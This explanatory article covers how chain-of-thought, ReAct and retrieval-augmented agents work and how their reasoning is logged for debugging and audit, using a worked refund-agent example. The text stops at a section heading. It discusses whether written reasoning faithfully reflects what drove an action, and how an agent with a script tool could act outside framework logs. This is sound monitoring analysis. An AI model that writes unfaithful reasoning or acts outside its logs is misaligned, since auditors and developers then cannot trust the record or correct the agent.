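# Chain-of-thought, ReAct and retrieval in AI agents: what logging their reasoning contributes to audit and debugging

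## How chain-of-thought, ReAct and retrieval-augmented agents work

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. It receives a task, calls tools such as a search engine or a company database, and uses the results to choose its next step until it finishes the task. Logs from conventional software mostly hold inputs, outputs and error messages. Many agents also write out reasoning in plain language before they act, and many fetch documents to act on. Developers can store this text with the record of the agent's actions, where an engineer looking for a fault or an auditor examining a decision can read it. Researchers disagree about how strong this text is as evidence of why an agent acted as it did, and their disagreement largely concerns how the text is produced.

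Chain-of-thought is reasoning in words that a model generates before it answers or acts. ReAct (from "reasoning" and "acting") is a pattern in which an agent alternates between thoughts, actions and observations. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, software fetches documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. An agent can use all three in a single run.

### Generating text from a context

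A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context is all the text the model can read at a given moment. From the context the model computes a probability for every possible next token; the software picks one, appends it to the context and repeats the procedure. For a question x and an answer y of N tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_N | x, y₁, …, y_N−1)

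Everything the model has written so far is input for what it writes next. Within a run, an earlier step can influence a later one only through the context or through changes the agent has made in the outside world. A developer can log the tokens, but the model computes each token through a long series of numerical operations that are not recorded in words.

### Chain-of-thought, from prompt to training

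Chain-of-thought began as a way of writing prompts. Developers already used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and then the new question. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added a chain of thought between each example's input and output. In one example, a man has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. A standard prompt gives only the answer, 11, while theirs first shows that 2 cans make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then had to solve a new problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. With the standard prompt, it answered 27. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

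With eight such examples in the prompt, the largest GPT and PaLM models more than doubled their score on GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems. The gain appeared only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Smaller models produced fluent but illogical chains and did worse than with standard prompts. Later work simplified the method. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), an instruction such as "Let's think step by step" is enough to trigger a chain without worked examples.

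Wei and colleagues also tried to find out what in the chain does the work. When they had the model print a row of dots as long as the equation the problem required, so that it spent extra computation without writing any reasoning, the score stayed near the baseline. It also stayed there when the model wrote its reasoning after the answer. This fits the mechanics of generation, since text that follows an answer cannot be input to it. In symbols, a model that writes reasoning r before its answer produces both with probability

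p(r, y | x) = p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

However, the question x stays in the context beside r, so the formula allows an answer that does not depend on r. The ablations show that written steps raise accuracy on average over many problems, but not that a given chain produced its answer. Wei and colleagues examined a sample of 50 correct answers from LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, and found two in which a faulty chain had reached the right result by coincidence. They described chain-of-thought as "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model" that suggests how it might have reached an answer, and added that fully characterising the underlying computation remained an open question.

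Developers have since moved this behaviour from the prompt into training. A reasoning model is trained, usually by reinforcement learning (a method that rewards outputs which reach a good result), to write out long reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide* describes two such models from 2025 as trained to think for longer before responding and to use tools within their chain of thought. OpenAI puts the length of the reasoning at a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per response, which developers can adjust with an "effort" setting. According to Anthropic's guide *Thinking*, its Claude models restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and drop approaches that fail.

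### The agent loop

A language model can only produce text, so to act it needs software that treats some of this text as commands. In a minimal example from OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, the developer sends the model a question about today's weather in Paris and a description of a function, get_weather, that takes a latitude and a longitude. The model returns a piece of reasoning and a request to call the function with the coordinates of Paris. The developer's code then calls a weather service, appends the temperature to the context and sends everything back to the model. On this second call, the model answers the question.

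For longer tasks, the software repeats the same round until the model returns a final answer instead of another tool request, or until the run reaches a limit on steps or tokens. The agent's trajectory is the full sequence of written reasoning, actions and observations.

The model proposes a call and the software executes it, so the software can log the request, the arguments and the result independently of what the model writes about them. For example, the software can log a payment when the payment function runs, but the model can write that the agent has checked an approval even if no check took place.

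### ReAct

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, joined chain-of-thought to the agent loop and gave the combination a formal description. At time step t an agent receives an observation o(t) from its environment and takes an action a(t). It chooses the action by a policy π(a(t) | c(t)), that is, a probability for each action given the context

c(t) = (o(1), a(1), …, o(t−1), a(t−1), o(t))

Let A be the set of actions the environment allows, for instance "search" or "pay". ReAct enlarges it to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. The agent may now, at any step, write a piece of text as its action. Such a text is a thought. It leaves the environment as it was and brings back no observation. Its whole effect is on the context:

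c(t+1) = (c(t), thought)

An action from A changes or queries the environment and does bring back an observation, so both enter the context:

c(t+1) = (c(t), a(t), o(t+1))

A thought can influence later steps because it is added to the context that the policy takes as input. The notation does not show how much influence the thought has in a given run.

The experiments used PaLM-540B with its weights unchanged, and the researchers taught it the pattern through examples in the prompt. They wrote six trajectories by hand for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and three for FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. The model could search for an entity and receive the first five sentences of its page, look up the next sentence on the page that contained a given string, or finish with an answer. The researchers deliberately made this interface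 weaker than the search technology of the time, to force the model to retrieve information through explicit reasoning. In its thoughts, the model broke the question into parts, picked facts out of an observation, did simple arithmetic, proposed a new search after a failed one and assembled the final answer.

On these question-answering tasks, every action came with a thought. On tasks with long series of actions, such as moving objects around a simulated household, the model decided when to write a thought and did so only occasionally, so a ReAct trajectory can contain many actions with no reasoning next to them. The agent performed better with thoughts than without them, but that comparison doesn't measure how useful the pattern is to a person reading the trajectory.

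### Reasoning between tool calls in current agents

Agents built on reasoning models no longer need hand-written ReAct examples, because the models are trained to reason between tool calls. Anthropic calls this interleaved thinking. In 2025 it was optional, and according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, developers using Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and earlier Claude 4 models switch it on with a header dated 14 May 2025. On newer models, it is automatic in the mode where Claude decides when and how much to think.

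Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* compares how a model handles one task with and without interleaved thinking. A user asks for the revenue from 150 units at 50 dollars each and how it compares with the monthly average. Without interleaving, the model reasons only at the start, then calls a calculator, queries a database and answers. With interleaving, it also reasons after the calculator returns 7,500 and again after the database returns 5,200, when it works out that the revenue is 44 per cent above average. The second sequence resembles ReAct in alternating reasoning with tool calls, although nobody prompted the model to do this.

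The alternation between reasoning and action is now looser than in the 2022 ReAct pattern. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* warns developers that Claude may skip thinking on any turn and that they should not build software that depends on it. OpenAI lists asynchronous tool calling among the new features of GPT-6. This lets the model keep reasoning or call other tools while it waits for a result, so it need not follow a strict order of thought, action and observation.

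The reasoning has also become harder to read. As in ReAct, the model still needs its earlier thoughts in the context, and OpenAI reports a gain of about 3 per cent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, when developers pass them back with the tool results. But the thoughts can be encrypted. Google's *Thought signatures* describes how this works for its Gemini models, and Gemini 3 rejects a function-calling request that omits the encrypted signature. OpenAI and Anthropic also encrypt reasoning and give developers a summary to read. A developer's record of a commercial reasoning model in 2026 therefore holds at best a summary of the thoughts, which a ReAct trajectory of 2022 included directly.

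### Retrieval-augmented generation

A trained model stores knowledge in its parameters, where people can't easily inspect or correct it. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) added a searchable collection of documents as a second store of knowledge. The system works in five steps.

1. Indexing. The researchers took a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 and cut each article into chunks of 100 words, 21 million in all. An encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers, computed a vector d(z) for each chunk z. Texts on similar matters should receive similar vectors.
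2. Query. When a question x comes in, a second encoder turns it into a vector q(x) of the same kind.
3. Ranking. The system scores each chunk by the inner product of d(z) and q(x), which is large when the two vectors point the same way, and keeps the k best. In training k was 5 or 10.
4. Insertion. The software joins the text of a retrieved chunk to the question, so that both stand in the model's context.
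5. Generation. The model writes its answer token by token from this longer context.

In the original design the model works out an answer's probability separately for each retrieved chunk and then adds the results, weighted by how well the chunk matched the question:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over the k best chunks z

A variant repeats this sum for every token, so different passages can contribute to different parts of one answer. Many later systems drop the weighting and put all the top passages into a single context.

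Retrieval is useful to an auditor because a log can hold the query, the ranked list of documents and the exact passages given to the model. Lewis and colleagues cited the ability to inspect retrieved knowledge as an advantage over knowledge stored in a model's parameters. But the model can still draw on its parameters. On Natural Questions, a set of questions with answers in Wikipedia, their system correctly answered 11.8 per cent of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer. The log therefore shows which passages the model could have used, but an auditor needs a separate test to establish whether the answer relied on them.

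The basic pipeline retrieves documents for every question, whether or not the model needs them. An agent can be more selective. The simplest of several ways to arrange this is to make search one of the agent's tools, as ReAct does. The model then searches when it lacks information its reasoning needs, and it often states what is missing in the thought before the call. If the results are poor, the model can rephrase the query and try again.

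Other designs use a software rule to decide when to search. Yao and colleagues tested one in which the model first answers from memory several times, with a new chain of thought each time. If the most common answer appears in fewer than half of the samples, the software treats this as a sign of weak knowledge and passes the question to the ReAct agent, which can search. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also lists RIND, a method that triggers retrieval according to the model's need for information. When the model requests a search itself, the log may include a stated purpose. To reconstruct why a rule triggered a search, a developer also has to log the rule and the values that set it off.

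### One refund decision, five records

Suppose an employee asks her company to refund a 140-euro train ticket. Company policy limits refunds to 120 euros per ticket unless a manager approved the higher price. The employee noted on the claim form that her manager agreed. An agent decides to pay the 140 euros.

Yao and colleagues built their comparison by removing parts of ReAct trajectories. Removing the thoughts, actions and observations leaves only the answer. Removing the actions and observations leaves a chain of thought, and removing only the thoughts leaves the actions and observations. The first three records below were made in the same way, and the fourth is the full ReAct trajectory. In these four, the developer has typed the refund rule into the agent's instructions. In the fifth, the agent searches the company's policy documents. The versions with actions also have one tool that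 looks up approvals and another that makes payments.

| Record | What it holds | What a reviewer can answer | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | "Refund 140 euros." | What did the agent decide? Is the sum above the limit? | Did the agent apply the exception or overlook the limit? |
| Chain-of-thought | Text noting that 140 exceeds 120, that the form mentions a manager's consent and that the exception applies; then the answer | Which rule and which facts does the text invoke? Does the conclusion follow from them? | Does an approval exist anywhere besides the employee's own note? |
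| Actions alone | A lookup that returns a manager's approval for the ticket; then the payment | Did the agent look for an approval before it paid? What did the database return? | Why did the agent make the lookup, and how did it interpret the result? |
| ReAct | The same lookup and payment, with a thought before each | What purpose did the agent state for each step? Does each thought agree with the observation before it? | Does the typed rule match the policy now in force? |
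| ReAct with retrieval | All of this, plus the search query, the ranked passages and the clause on ticket prices | Which version of the policy was in the context? Does the agent's paraphrase match the clause? | Did the clause and the thoughts determine the decision? |

The records differ most when something has gone wrong. If the manager had approved a hotel for the same trip but not the ticket, the answer would look the same as before, and so would the chain of thought, since it relied on the employee's note. A reviewer with only the actions would see that the database returned a hotel approval and that the agent paid for a train ticket immediately afterwards. The reviewer could place the error between those two steps but could not tell whether the agent misread the entry or ignored it. Between those steps, the ReAct record might also show the agent's thought that the manager has approved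 the trip and that the ticket is therefore covered. A developer would then know that the agent had confused approval of the trip with approval of the ticket, and might rewrite the instructions or make the lookup tool return the approved item in a separate field.

That diagnosis assumes that the thought influenced the payment, but the agent might have paid even without it. Researchers call written reasoning faithful to the extent that it reflects what actually produced an answer or action, and the value of thoughts as audit evidence depends on how faithful they are.

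## How an agent's reasoning and actions are logged

A reviewer can examine whether the refund agent's thought was faithful only if the developer stored the thought, the payment and the text the model received beforehand. The software around the model, not the model itself, writes the event log, a record of each model call and tool call with its inputs and results. The developer decides what goes into the log, but the model's provider controls how much of the reasoning text leaves its servers.

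### Spans and traces

Agent developers have borrowed their log format from distributed tracing, a technique for following one request through many services. Its basic unit is the span, a record of a single operation with a name, start time, end time and attributes. Each span has its own identifier and records that of its parent, the span under which it ran. All spans of one run share a trace identifier, so software can collect them from several machines and rebuild the run as a tree.

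For the refund agent, the top span covers the whole run. Its child spans record each call to the model, the search in the policy documents, the approval lookup and the payment. An engineer can see from this tree which operations ran, in what order, how long they took and which of them failed. The tree is less useful for finding out why they ran, because the lookup and the payment are both children of the run and their identifiers don't connect the manager's approval to the decision to pay. A reviewer has to look for that connection in the text the model read and wrote.

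Greptime (2026), a database company, points out that conventional tracing has span types for web requests and database queries but none for invoking an agent. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, has therefore written conventions for generative AI. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives a model call the operation name "chat", a document search "retrieval" and a tool call "execute_tool". A companion document, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, extends the scheme to agents.

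These OpenTelemetry conventions are not yet stable. They still had the status "Development" when the project moved them out of its main collection and into a separate repository, where its notice *Moved* now directs developers. Until they are stable, existing logging libraries should keep the version they already use unless the developer opts in to the newest one. Two agents can therefore both follow OpenTelemetry but use different field names, so an auditor comparing their logs needs to know which version each one used.

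The conventions have a place for reasoning. In OpenTelemetry's Python library, a message consists of parts, and thinking content received from the model goes in a "reasoning" part, separate from the parts for ordinary text and tool calls. However, the reasoning part belongs to the message content, which OpenTelemetry tells logging libraries to leave out by default.

### One logged step of the refund agent

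In the faulty refund, the manager had approved a hotel, but the agent paid for a train ticket. The model call between the lookup and the payment could produce the following record. The field names and default settings are OpenTelemetry's, and the values are invented.

| Field | Value | Use to a reviewer | On by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace identifier | 4c1f…09 | Groups the step with the rest of the run | Yes |
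| Span and parent identifiers | b7e2…; parent 90aa… (the agent run) | Places the step in the tree | Yes |
| Start and end time | 10:14:07 to 10:14:11 | Gives order and duration | Yes |
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | chat | Identifies a model call | Yes |
| `gen_ai.request.model` and `gen_ai.response.model` | model-a; model-a-0826 | Gives the model requested and the exact version that answered | Yes |
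| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` and `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | 2,310; 184 | Shows how much text the model read and wrote | Yes |
| `gen_ai.system_instructions` | "Decide refund claims under company policy …" | Shows the developer's standing instructions | No |
| `gen_ai.input.messages` | Claim form; clause on ticket prices; lookup result "hotel: approved" | Shows what the model could read | No |
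| `gen_ai.output.messages`, reasoning part | "The manager approved the trip, so the ticket is covered." | Gives the stated reason | No |
| `gen_ai.output.messages`, tool call part | pay; 140 euros; call_81 | Gives the action the model requested | No |

The two model fields can differ because developers often request a model by a general name. In OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples*, the request is for "gpt-4" and the answer comes from "gpt-4-0613". An engineer needs the exact version to reproduce a failure.

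The payment produces another span, "execute_tool pay". It carries the same call identifier, call_81, so a reviewer can check that the software executed what the model had requested. The tool's name is recorded by default, but its arguments and result are not. With the default settings, the log shows that the agent looked up an approval and then called the payment tool without an error. The log would look the same if the manager had approved the ticket, because the information that distinguishes the correct refund from the faulty one is in fields the developer has to switch on.

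OpenTelemetry also leaves the search query and the list of retrieved documents off by default. When the list is logged, each document's entry needs only an identifier and a relevance score. A log with only these fields identifies the policy document but doesn't include the clause, so the reviewer has to find the wording in the next model call's input messages or in an archived copy of the policy.

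### Recording inside the framework and at its boundary

Most logging code runs inside the agent framework, where the prompt, the model's reply and the tool result are available. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package of this type. The package replaces each public method of an agent with a wrapper. When the agent calls the method, the wrapper creates a span identifier, records a start event with a summary of the arguments and runs the original method. It then records the duration and a summary of the result. If the method fails, the wrapper records the error and passes it on.

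AgentTrace sorts events into three groups called surfaces. The operational surface holds these method calls. The contextual surface holds exchanges with outside systems, such as web services, databases and files, which the package captures by patching common Python libraries while the agent runs. The cognitive surface holds prompts, completions and reasoning text. In the refund run, the call to the payment method would be operational, the query to the approvals database would be contextual, and the thought that the ticket is covered would be cognitive. Every event has a timestamp, a trace identifier and a span identifier, so a reviewer can match a thought with the query before it and the payment after it.

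To find reasoning, the wrapper searches the model's output for markers such as XML tags or JSON fields with names like "plan" and "reflection". If it finds a marked segment, it logs the segment as a cognitive event and returns the rest of the output as the answer. If it finds none, it returns the output unchanged, so reasoning written as ordinary prose is not logged as a cognitive event.

AlSayyad and colleagues require every record to be faithful to the agent's internal as well as its external behaviour. Their extraction procedure can at best guarantee a faithful copy of the text, because no parser can establish whether the text matches the computation that led to the payment. They report no measurements of how reliably the extraction works or how much it slows an agent down. They designed the package so that a logging failure never blocks execution. This keeps the agent running, but it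 means a payment can go through without a complete record, so an auditor can't treat a missing entry as evidence that nothing happened.

A wrapper also misses activity that bypasses the framework. If the refund agent had a tool for running scripts, it could write a script that sends money through the bank's own interface. The framework would log that the script tool ran, but the transfer might not appear. *AgentSight* (2025) therefore presents a system that monitors the agent from outside. It uses eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside an operating system's kernel. Some probes read the agent's traffic with the model at the SSL library, which encrypts it. Others record activity in the kernel, which handles requests to start a program, open a file or make a network connection. A correlation engine then links the model's messages to the system events they set off. The developer doesn't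 have to add logging code to the agent.

AlSayyad and colleagues object that systems such as AgentSight, which observe an agent from outside, offer little insight into its intent and internal reasoning. A kernel event shows that a process opened a connection to the bank, but the reviewer still needs the agent's own records to learn why. The probes can also read only what reaches the customer's machine, so when a provider sends reasoning in encrypted form, AgentSight captures the encrypted string.

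### How often logs include reasoning and permissions

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026. It compares the studies on logging by where, what and how each system logs. "Where" covers whole runs, single model or tool calls, and messages between agents or components. "How" covers instrumentation inside the framework and interception at its boundary. Most systems log inside the framework, and only a few combine the two methods, although each supplies information that the other lacks.

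The content of an agent's log falls into five types: the context of the execution (which agents took part and in what state), inputs and results, quantitative data such as timing and token use, reasoning, and permissions. Wang and colleagues found that systems commonly record the first three, while fewer record reasoning and permissions. They explain that software can observe a call and its duration directly, but someone has to expose the reasoning or attach the permission to the action. If the log lacks this information, later analysis can only infer it.

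The comparison of logging systems covers 16 of the 90 studies, nearly all of them research prototypes. It is reasonable evidence of what researchers have chosen to record, but not of how often companies log their agents' reasoning.

For the refund agent, missing permission records matter as much as missing reasoning. A log could include the 140-euro payment and a thought for every step, yet have no entry showing that the agent was authorised to pay more than 120 euros. The thought that an exception applies is only the model's claim, so evidence of authority has to come from the system that enforces the company's access rules. The developer has to log that evidence with the payment.

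### Raw, summarised, reconstructed and missing reasoning

A reasoning field can hold text from different sources. Raw reasoning is the text the model generated. A company can log it when it runs the model on its own servers, or when the agent writes its thoughts into its ordinary output, as ReAct agents do. Some commercial reasoning models also used to return it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave customers its full thinking, according to an older Anthropic documentation page. With the Claude 4 models, Anthropic switched to summaries and told the rare customers who needed the full text to contact its sales team.

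Anthropic states in its current documentation that no display setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can choose between a summary and an empty field. A different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. Anthropic says that summaries preserve the key ideas, but customers can't check this without the original. Anthropic bills customers for the full reasoning, so the token count in the log shows roughly how much the summary condensed it, but not what was left out.

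Small omissions in a summary of an agent's reasoning can change the diagnosis of an error. Suppose the refund agent's raw thought was that the entry names only a hotel, but that approval of the trip probably extends to the ticket. A summary might state that the agent checked the approval and found the ticket covered. An engineer who reads the summary would suspect that the model misread the database entry and might change the format of the lookup result. The raw text would show that the model read the entry correctly but applied the rule too broadly, which calls for clearer instructions.

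Several recent Claude models can write progress updates between tool calls. These are short notes to the person watching the agent about what the model has found and what it will do next. When a developer switches summaries on, the notes arrive in the same type of block as the reasoning, and the developer can't tell the two apart. A log of these blocks may therefore mix reasoning with messages to the user.

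Customers of OpenAI and Google, too, can log at most a summary of the model's reasoning. OpenTelemetry's definition of the reasoning part includes only a field for the text and the label "reasoning", so developers have to record separately whether the text is raw or a summary if they want reviewers to know.

Reconstructed reasoning comes from a model that analyzes the run afterwards. Watson, a framework by Rombaut and colleagues, takes the agent's observable inputs and outputs and generates candidate reasoning that could connect them. It requires no changes to the agent's architecture, and it can suggest an explanation where the original log has none. But Wang and colleagues caution that this reasoning is inferred rather than emitted by the agent, and that the same execution evidence may yield different reconstructions. For the faulty refund, a model working from the hotel approval and the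 payment could write that the agent misread the entry or that it ignored it, and both versions would fit the record. An engineer can test a reconstruction as a hypothesis, but it adds no evidence beyond the inputs and outputs it was generated from.

Logs often contain no reasoning text. Anthropic's newer models return an empty reasoning field unless the developer asks for a summary. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, describes opening the session logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and finding a 600-character signature and no text. The signature contains the full reasoning, encrypted with a key that Anthropic holds. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the reply is not a dependable workaround, since several models may refuse.

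An empty field can also mean that the model skipped thinking, or that the developer never turned on message content capture. Anthropic's format lets a reviewer distinguish some of these cases. Withheld reasoning arrives as a block with a signature but no text, while skipped thinking produces no block. When Anthropic redacts reasoning for safety, it returns a different type of block, which software that selects only "thinking" blocks silently drops. A developer who logs only the readable text can't tell any of these cases apart.

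### Recording the context at each step

A complete list of an agent's thoughts doesn't show which ones the model could read when it acted. In ReAct's formulation, a thought affects later steps only through the context, and software can remove a thought from the context even though it remains in the log.

Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models keep the thinking from earlier turns of a conversation, but with Claude Haiku 4.5 and older Haiku models, Anthropic's servers delete it from the context as soon as the user sends a new message. Suppose the refund agent finds the hotel approval and concludes that the ticket is not covered. It asks the employee whether she has another approval, she replies that her manager agreed to the whole trip, and the agent pays. Both models would leave the same log, with the thought that the ticket is not covered a few lines above the payment. The Opus agent would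 still have had that thought in its context when it paid, while the Haiku agent would have had the lookup result but not its own conclusion from it. A reviewer who didn't know about the deletion might accuse the Haiku agent of disregarding its own finding.

Thoughts can drop out of the context in other ways. If a developer switches a conversation from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5, the second model can't read the first one's thinking blocks, and the servers discard them without an error. The agent framework may also shorten the context. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent System Operations* that many frameworks use a sliding window, which can discard early but important instructions, such as the 120-euro limit in a long refund conversation. AgentTrace's logging wrapper returns the model's answer without the reasoning segment, so if the agent's code builds the next context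 from that answer, the reasoning is kept only in the log.

Even if a developer logs the exact input of every call to a commercial model, the log may include text that the model never received. Anthropic, for example, advises developers to send back all earlier thinking blocks, but its servers may remove some before passing the input to the model. A reviewer can check for this indirectly by using the exact model version to find which deletion rule applied, and by looking at the input token count, which includes only the blocks that the model received.

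When a reasoning block stays in the context, Anthropic's servers decrypt its signature and reconstruct the original reasoning for the model. The developer's log holds only the summary, so the developer can't read part of what the model receives, even with a correct list of the blocks in the context.

### Storage, personal data and retention

Storing every input in full is expensive, because each model call includes most of what came before it. If an agent takes n steps and each adds m tokens to the context, the stored inputs add up to

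m · (1 + 2 + … + n) = m · n(n + 1)/2 tokens

If each step of a 50-step run adds 1,000 tokens, logging the full context at every step stores 1,275,000 tokens, although the run contains only 50,000 tokens of distinct text. A developer can avoid most of the duplication by storing each message once and listing, for every step, the identifiers of the messages in its context.

OpenTelemetry describes three ways to handle content. The default is to record none. Developers can also record it directly on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable where volumes are manageable and the storage complies with any privacy rules, for example in testing. For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, it recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference on the span, although it has not yet documented a common format for these references. Some libraries can also shorten long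 messages to save space, but a shortened input can no longer prove whether the model received a particular clause.

Another common way to reduce the amount of data stored is sampling, in which the monitoring software keeps only some of the spans. This is usually adequate for measuring response times, but an auditor may need the record of a specific refund that the sample left out. OpenTelemetry allows for this by recommending that libraries with a function for uploading content call it regardless of the sampling decision.

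Logged content is also sensitive, and OpenTelemetry attaches warnings to the fields for messages, tool arguments, tool results and search queries. The refund claim names the employee, her manager and her destination. The agent's reasoning may repeat all three, so her name could remain there even if the company removed it from the tool results. The reasoning can also contain guesses that are in no other company record, such as that the journey looks like a private trip. External storage helps because the company can give engineers access to the timings and error messages while letting only a few reviewers open the text.

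The company also has to decide how long to keep each part, subject to any legal duty to retain logs. If it deletes the content after a month and keeps the spans for a year, an auditor in the sixth month can establish that the payment tool ran, but not how much it paid or what reason the agent gave. Keeping the encrypted signatures doesn't help, because the company can't decrypt them. Similarly, if the company overwrites the travel policy that the agent retrieved, and the log holds only a document identifier and a score, the auditor can no longer establish what the clause on ticket prices required on the day of the refund.

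## The view that written reasoning makes agents easier to debug

Suppose the company's developer has stored the full record of the faulty refund, including the thought "The manager approved the trip, so the ticket is covered." On the most favourable view of written reasoning, the developer needs this sentence most. It shows how the agent interpreted the database entry and why it then paid the refund, and earlier thoughts show what it had planned to check. The developer can look for the first mistaken thought, correct it or the instructions behind it, and run the agent again.

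In conventional software, an engineer can step through the program to the line that produced a wrong decision. No line of code contains an agent's decision, so the agent's written thought is the only readable text between an observation and an action such as a payment.

Debugging can use weaker evidence than an audit, so a written thought can help a developer even if it is an incomplete account of the model's computation. The developer can treat the thought as a lead, change something and check whether the fault disappears. If the thought is misleading, the developer loses some time, but an auditor who relied on it could reach a wrong finding about why the company paid.

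Yao and colleagues argued in 2022 that ReAct makes agents easier to debug because a person can read the thoughts to see the basis for an action. They said a person can also tell retrieved facts from those the model supplied from memory, whereas the two look the same in a plain chain-of-thought.

### What the ReAct error labels show

The ReAct study used PaLM-540B, a model several generations old, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest. ReAct answered 27.4 per cent of HotpotQA questions correctly, slightly fewer than chain-of-thought at 29.4 per cent. On FEVER, ReAct scored 60.9 per cent and chain-of-thought 56.3 per cent. An agent with actions but no thoughts scored 25.7 per cent on HotpotQA and 58.9 per cent on FEVER, so the thoughts added about two points on each benchmark.

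The error analysis is more directly relevant to debugging. Yao and colleagues randomly selected 200 HotpotQA trajectories, 50 with correct and 50 with incorrect answers from each of the two methods. They labelled them by hand and sorted the failures into four types. The last column below is an inference from their definitions.

| Type of failure | Chain-of-thought | ReAct | What a reader needs to recognise it |
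|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (invented facts or reasoning) | 56% | 0% | The thoughts, and a source to check them against |
| Reasoning error, including endless repetition | 16% | 47% | The thoughts; for repetition, the actions are enough |
| Search returned nothing useful | Does not apply | 23% | The search and its result |
| Right answer in a form the benchmark did not accept | 28% | 29% | The answer and the benchmark's own answer |

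These labels point to different repairs. A model that invents facts needs a source, while an agent with useless search results needs a better search tool. The labels also led to an improvement. Because ReAct invented fewer facts than chain-of-thought but made more reasoning errors, Yao and colleagues combined the two methods in both directions. The rule already mentioned calls on ReAct when repeated chains of thought disagree, and the reverse takes a majority vote over such chains when ReAct finds no answer. The better combination on each benchmark scored 35.1 per cent on HotpotQA and 64.6 per cent on FEVER, against 33.4 and 60.4 per cent for the vote alone.

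Reading the text also exposed faults that a developer who checked only the answers would have missed. Among the correct answers, 14 per cent of the chain-of-thought trajectories and 6 per cent of the ReAct trajectories contained invented facts or reasoning.

However, the analysis does not measure how much the thoughts helped the labellers. They labelled no trajectories from the agent without thoughts, although some of its failures, such as empty searches and repeated actions, would have been just as visible. The study also doesn't report how long the labelling took or whether two people would have chosen the same labels. Finally, the labels describe the text, and a bad thought may not have caused the wrong answer it appears with if invented reasoning can also appear with a correct one.

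### Editing a thought

The study's strongest evidence that thoughts can influence an agent is a demonstration in ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent finds and moves objects in a simulated household. The agent had failed a task after writing a thought with an invented statement at its 17th step. A person deleted that statement and added some hints to another thought at the 23rd step. The agent then continued from the edited text and completed the task. Yao and colleagues point out that the person had to edit only two thoughts, whereas steering the agent by hand would have meant typing tens of actions.

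In the ALFWorld experiments the model always chose its most probable next token, so an unedited rerun would presumably have failed again, and the change in outcome can be attributed to the edits. It is less clear which edit mattered, because the hints gave the agent information it hadn't had before. Similarly, a developer could stop the faulty refund by inserting "this approval covers only the hotel" into the context, and this might work even if the agent's original thought had played no part in the payment. The demonstration shows that text in the context can steer an agent. To show that the invented sentence had caused the failure, the researchers would have had to delete it and change nothing else. They left a systematic study of thought editing to future work.

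Developers can edit thoughts in this way only if they have the raw text. When they have only a summary of a commercial model's reasoning, editing it doesn't change what the model reads, so they can edit only the instructions or the tool results.

### The 2024 critique of ReAct prompting

With the best of six prompts, ReAct solved 71 per cent of 134 ALFWorld games, against 45 per cent for the agent without thoughts. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested whether the thoughts caused the improvement by changing only the worked examples in the prompt. One variant gathered all the thoughts at the start of each example. Another replaced them with a placebo, a stock phrase that gave no information about the task. A third used examples of a different type of household task from the one the agent had to solve.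 The table gives the percentage of games solved.

| Model | Standard ReAct prompt | Thoughts at the start | Placebo thoughts | Examples of another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.7 | 61.9 | 41 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 50 | 30 | 6.6 |

All three GPT models did better when the thoughts were not interleaved with the actions, and the placebo did them little or no harm. When the examples came from another task, every model failed almost completely. Verma and colleagues concluded that ReAct's gains came from the similarity between the examples and the task, not from the interleaving or the content of the thoughts.

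This is too strong as an explanation of the original result. Yao and colleagues used the same examples in their prompts with and without thoughts, so similarity was equal in both and can't explain the gap between 71 and 45 per cent. Claude 3 Opus doesn't fit the conclusion either, since it solved 34 of 60 games with real thoughts in the examples and 18 with placebos. The starting scores are also low. An older GPT-3 model solved 78.4 per cent of the games in the ReAct study, with the prompts that had worked best for PaLM, so the later models may have performed poorly with the prompt format for reasons unrelated to thoughts. All the experiments in the critique use this one game.

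Despite this critique, a thought can help a person find an error even if it adds nothing to the agent's score. But if a GPT model plays equally well with placebos in its examples, a developer can't assume that better-written thoughts will improve its behaviour, and replacing the examples may do much more. The game also rejected the action that followed 40 per cent of GPT-3.5-Instruct's thoughts, so a failed step often came after a sensible plan. Developers have to test separately for each model whether an agent's actions follow its thoughts.

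### Finding the step that caused a failure

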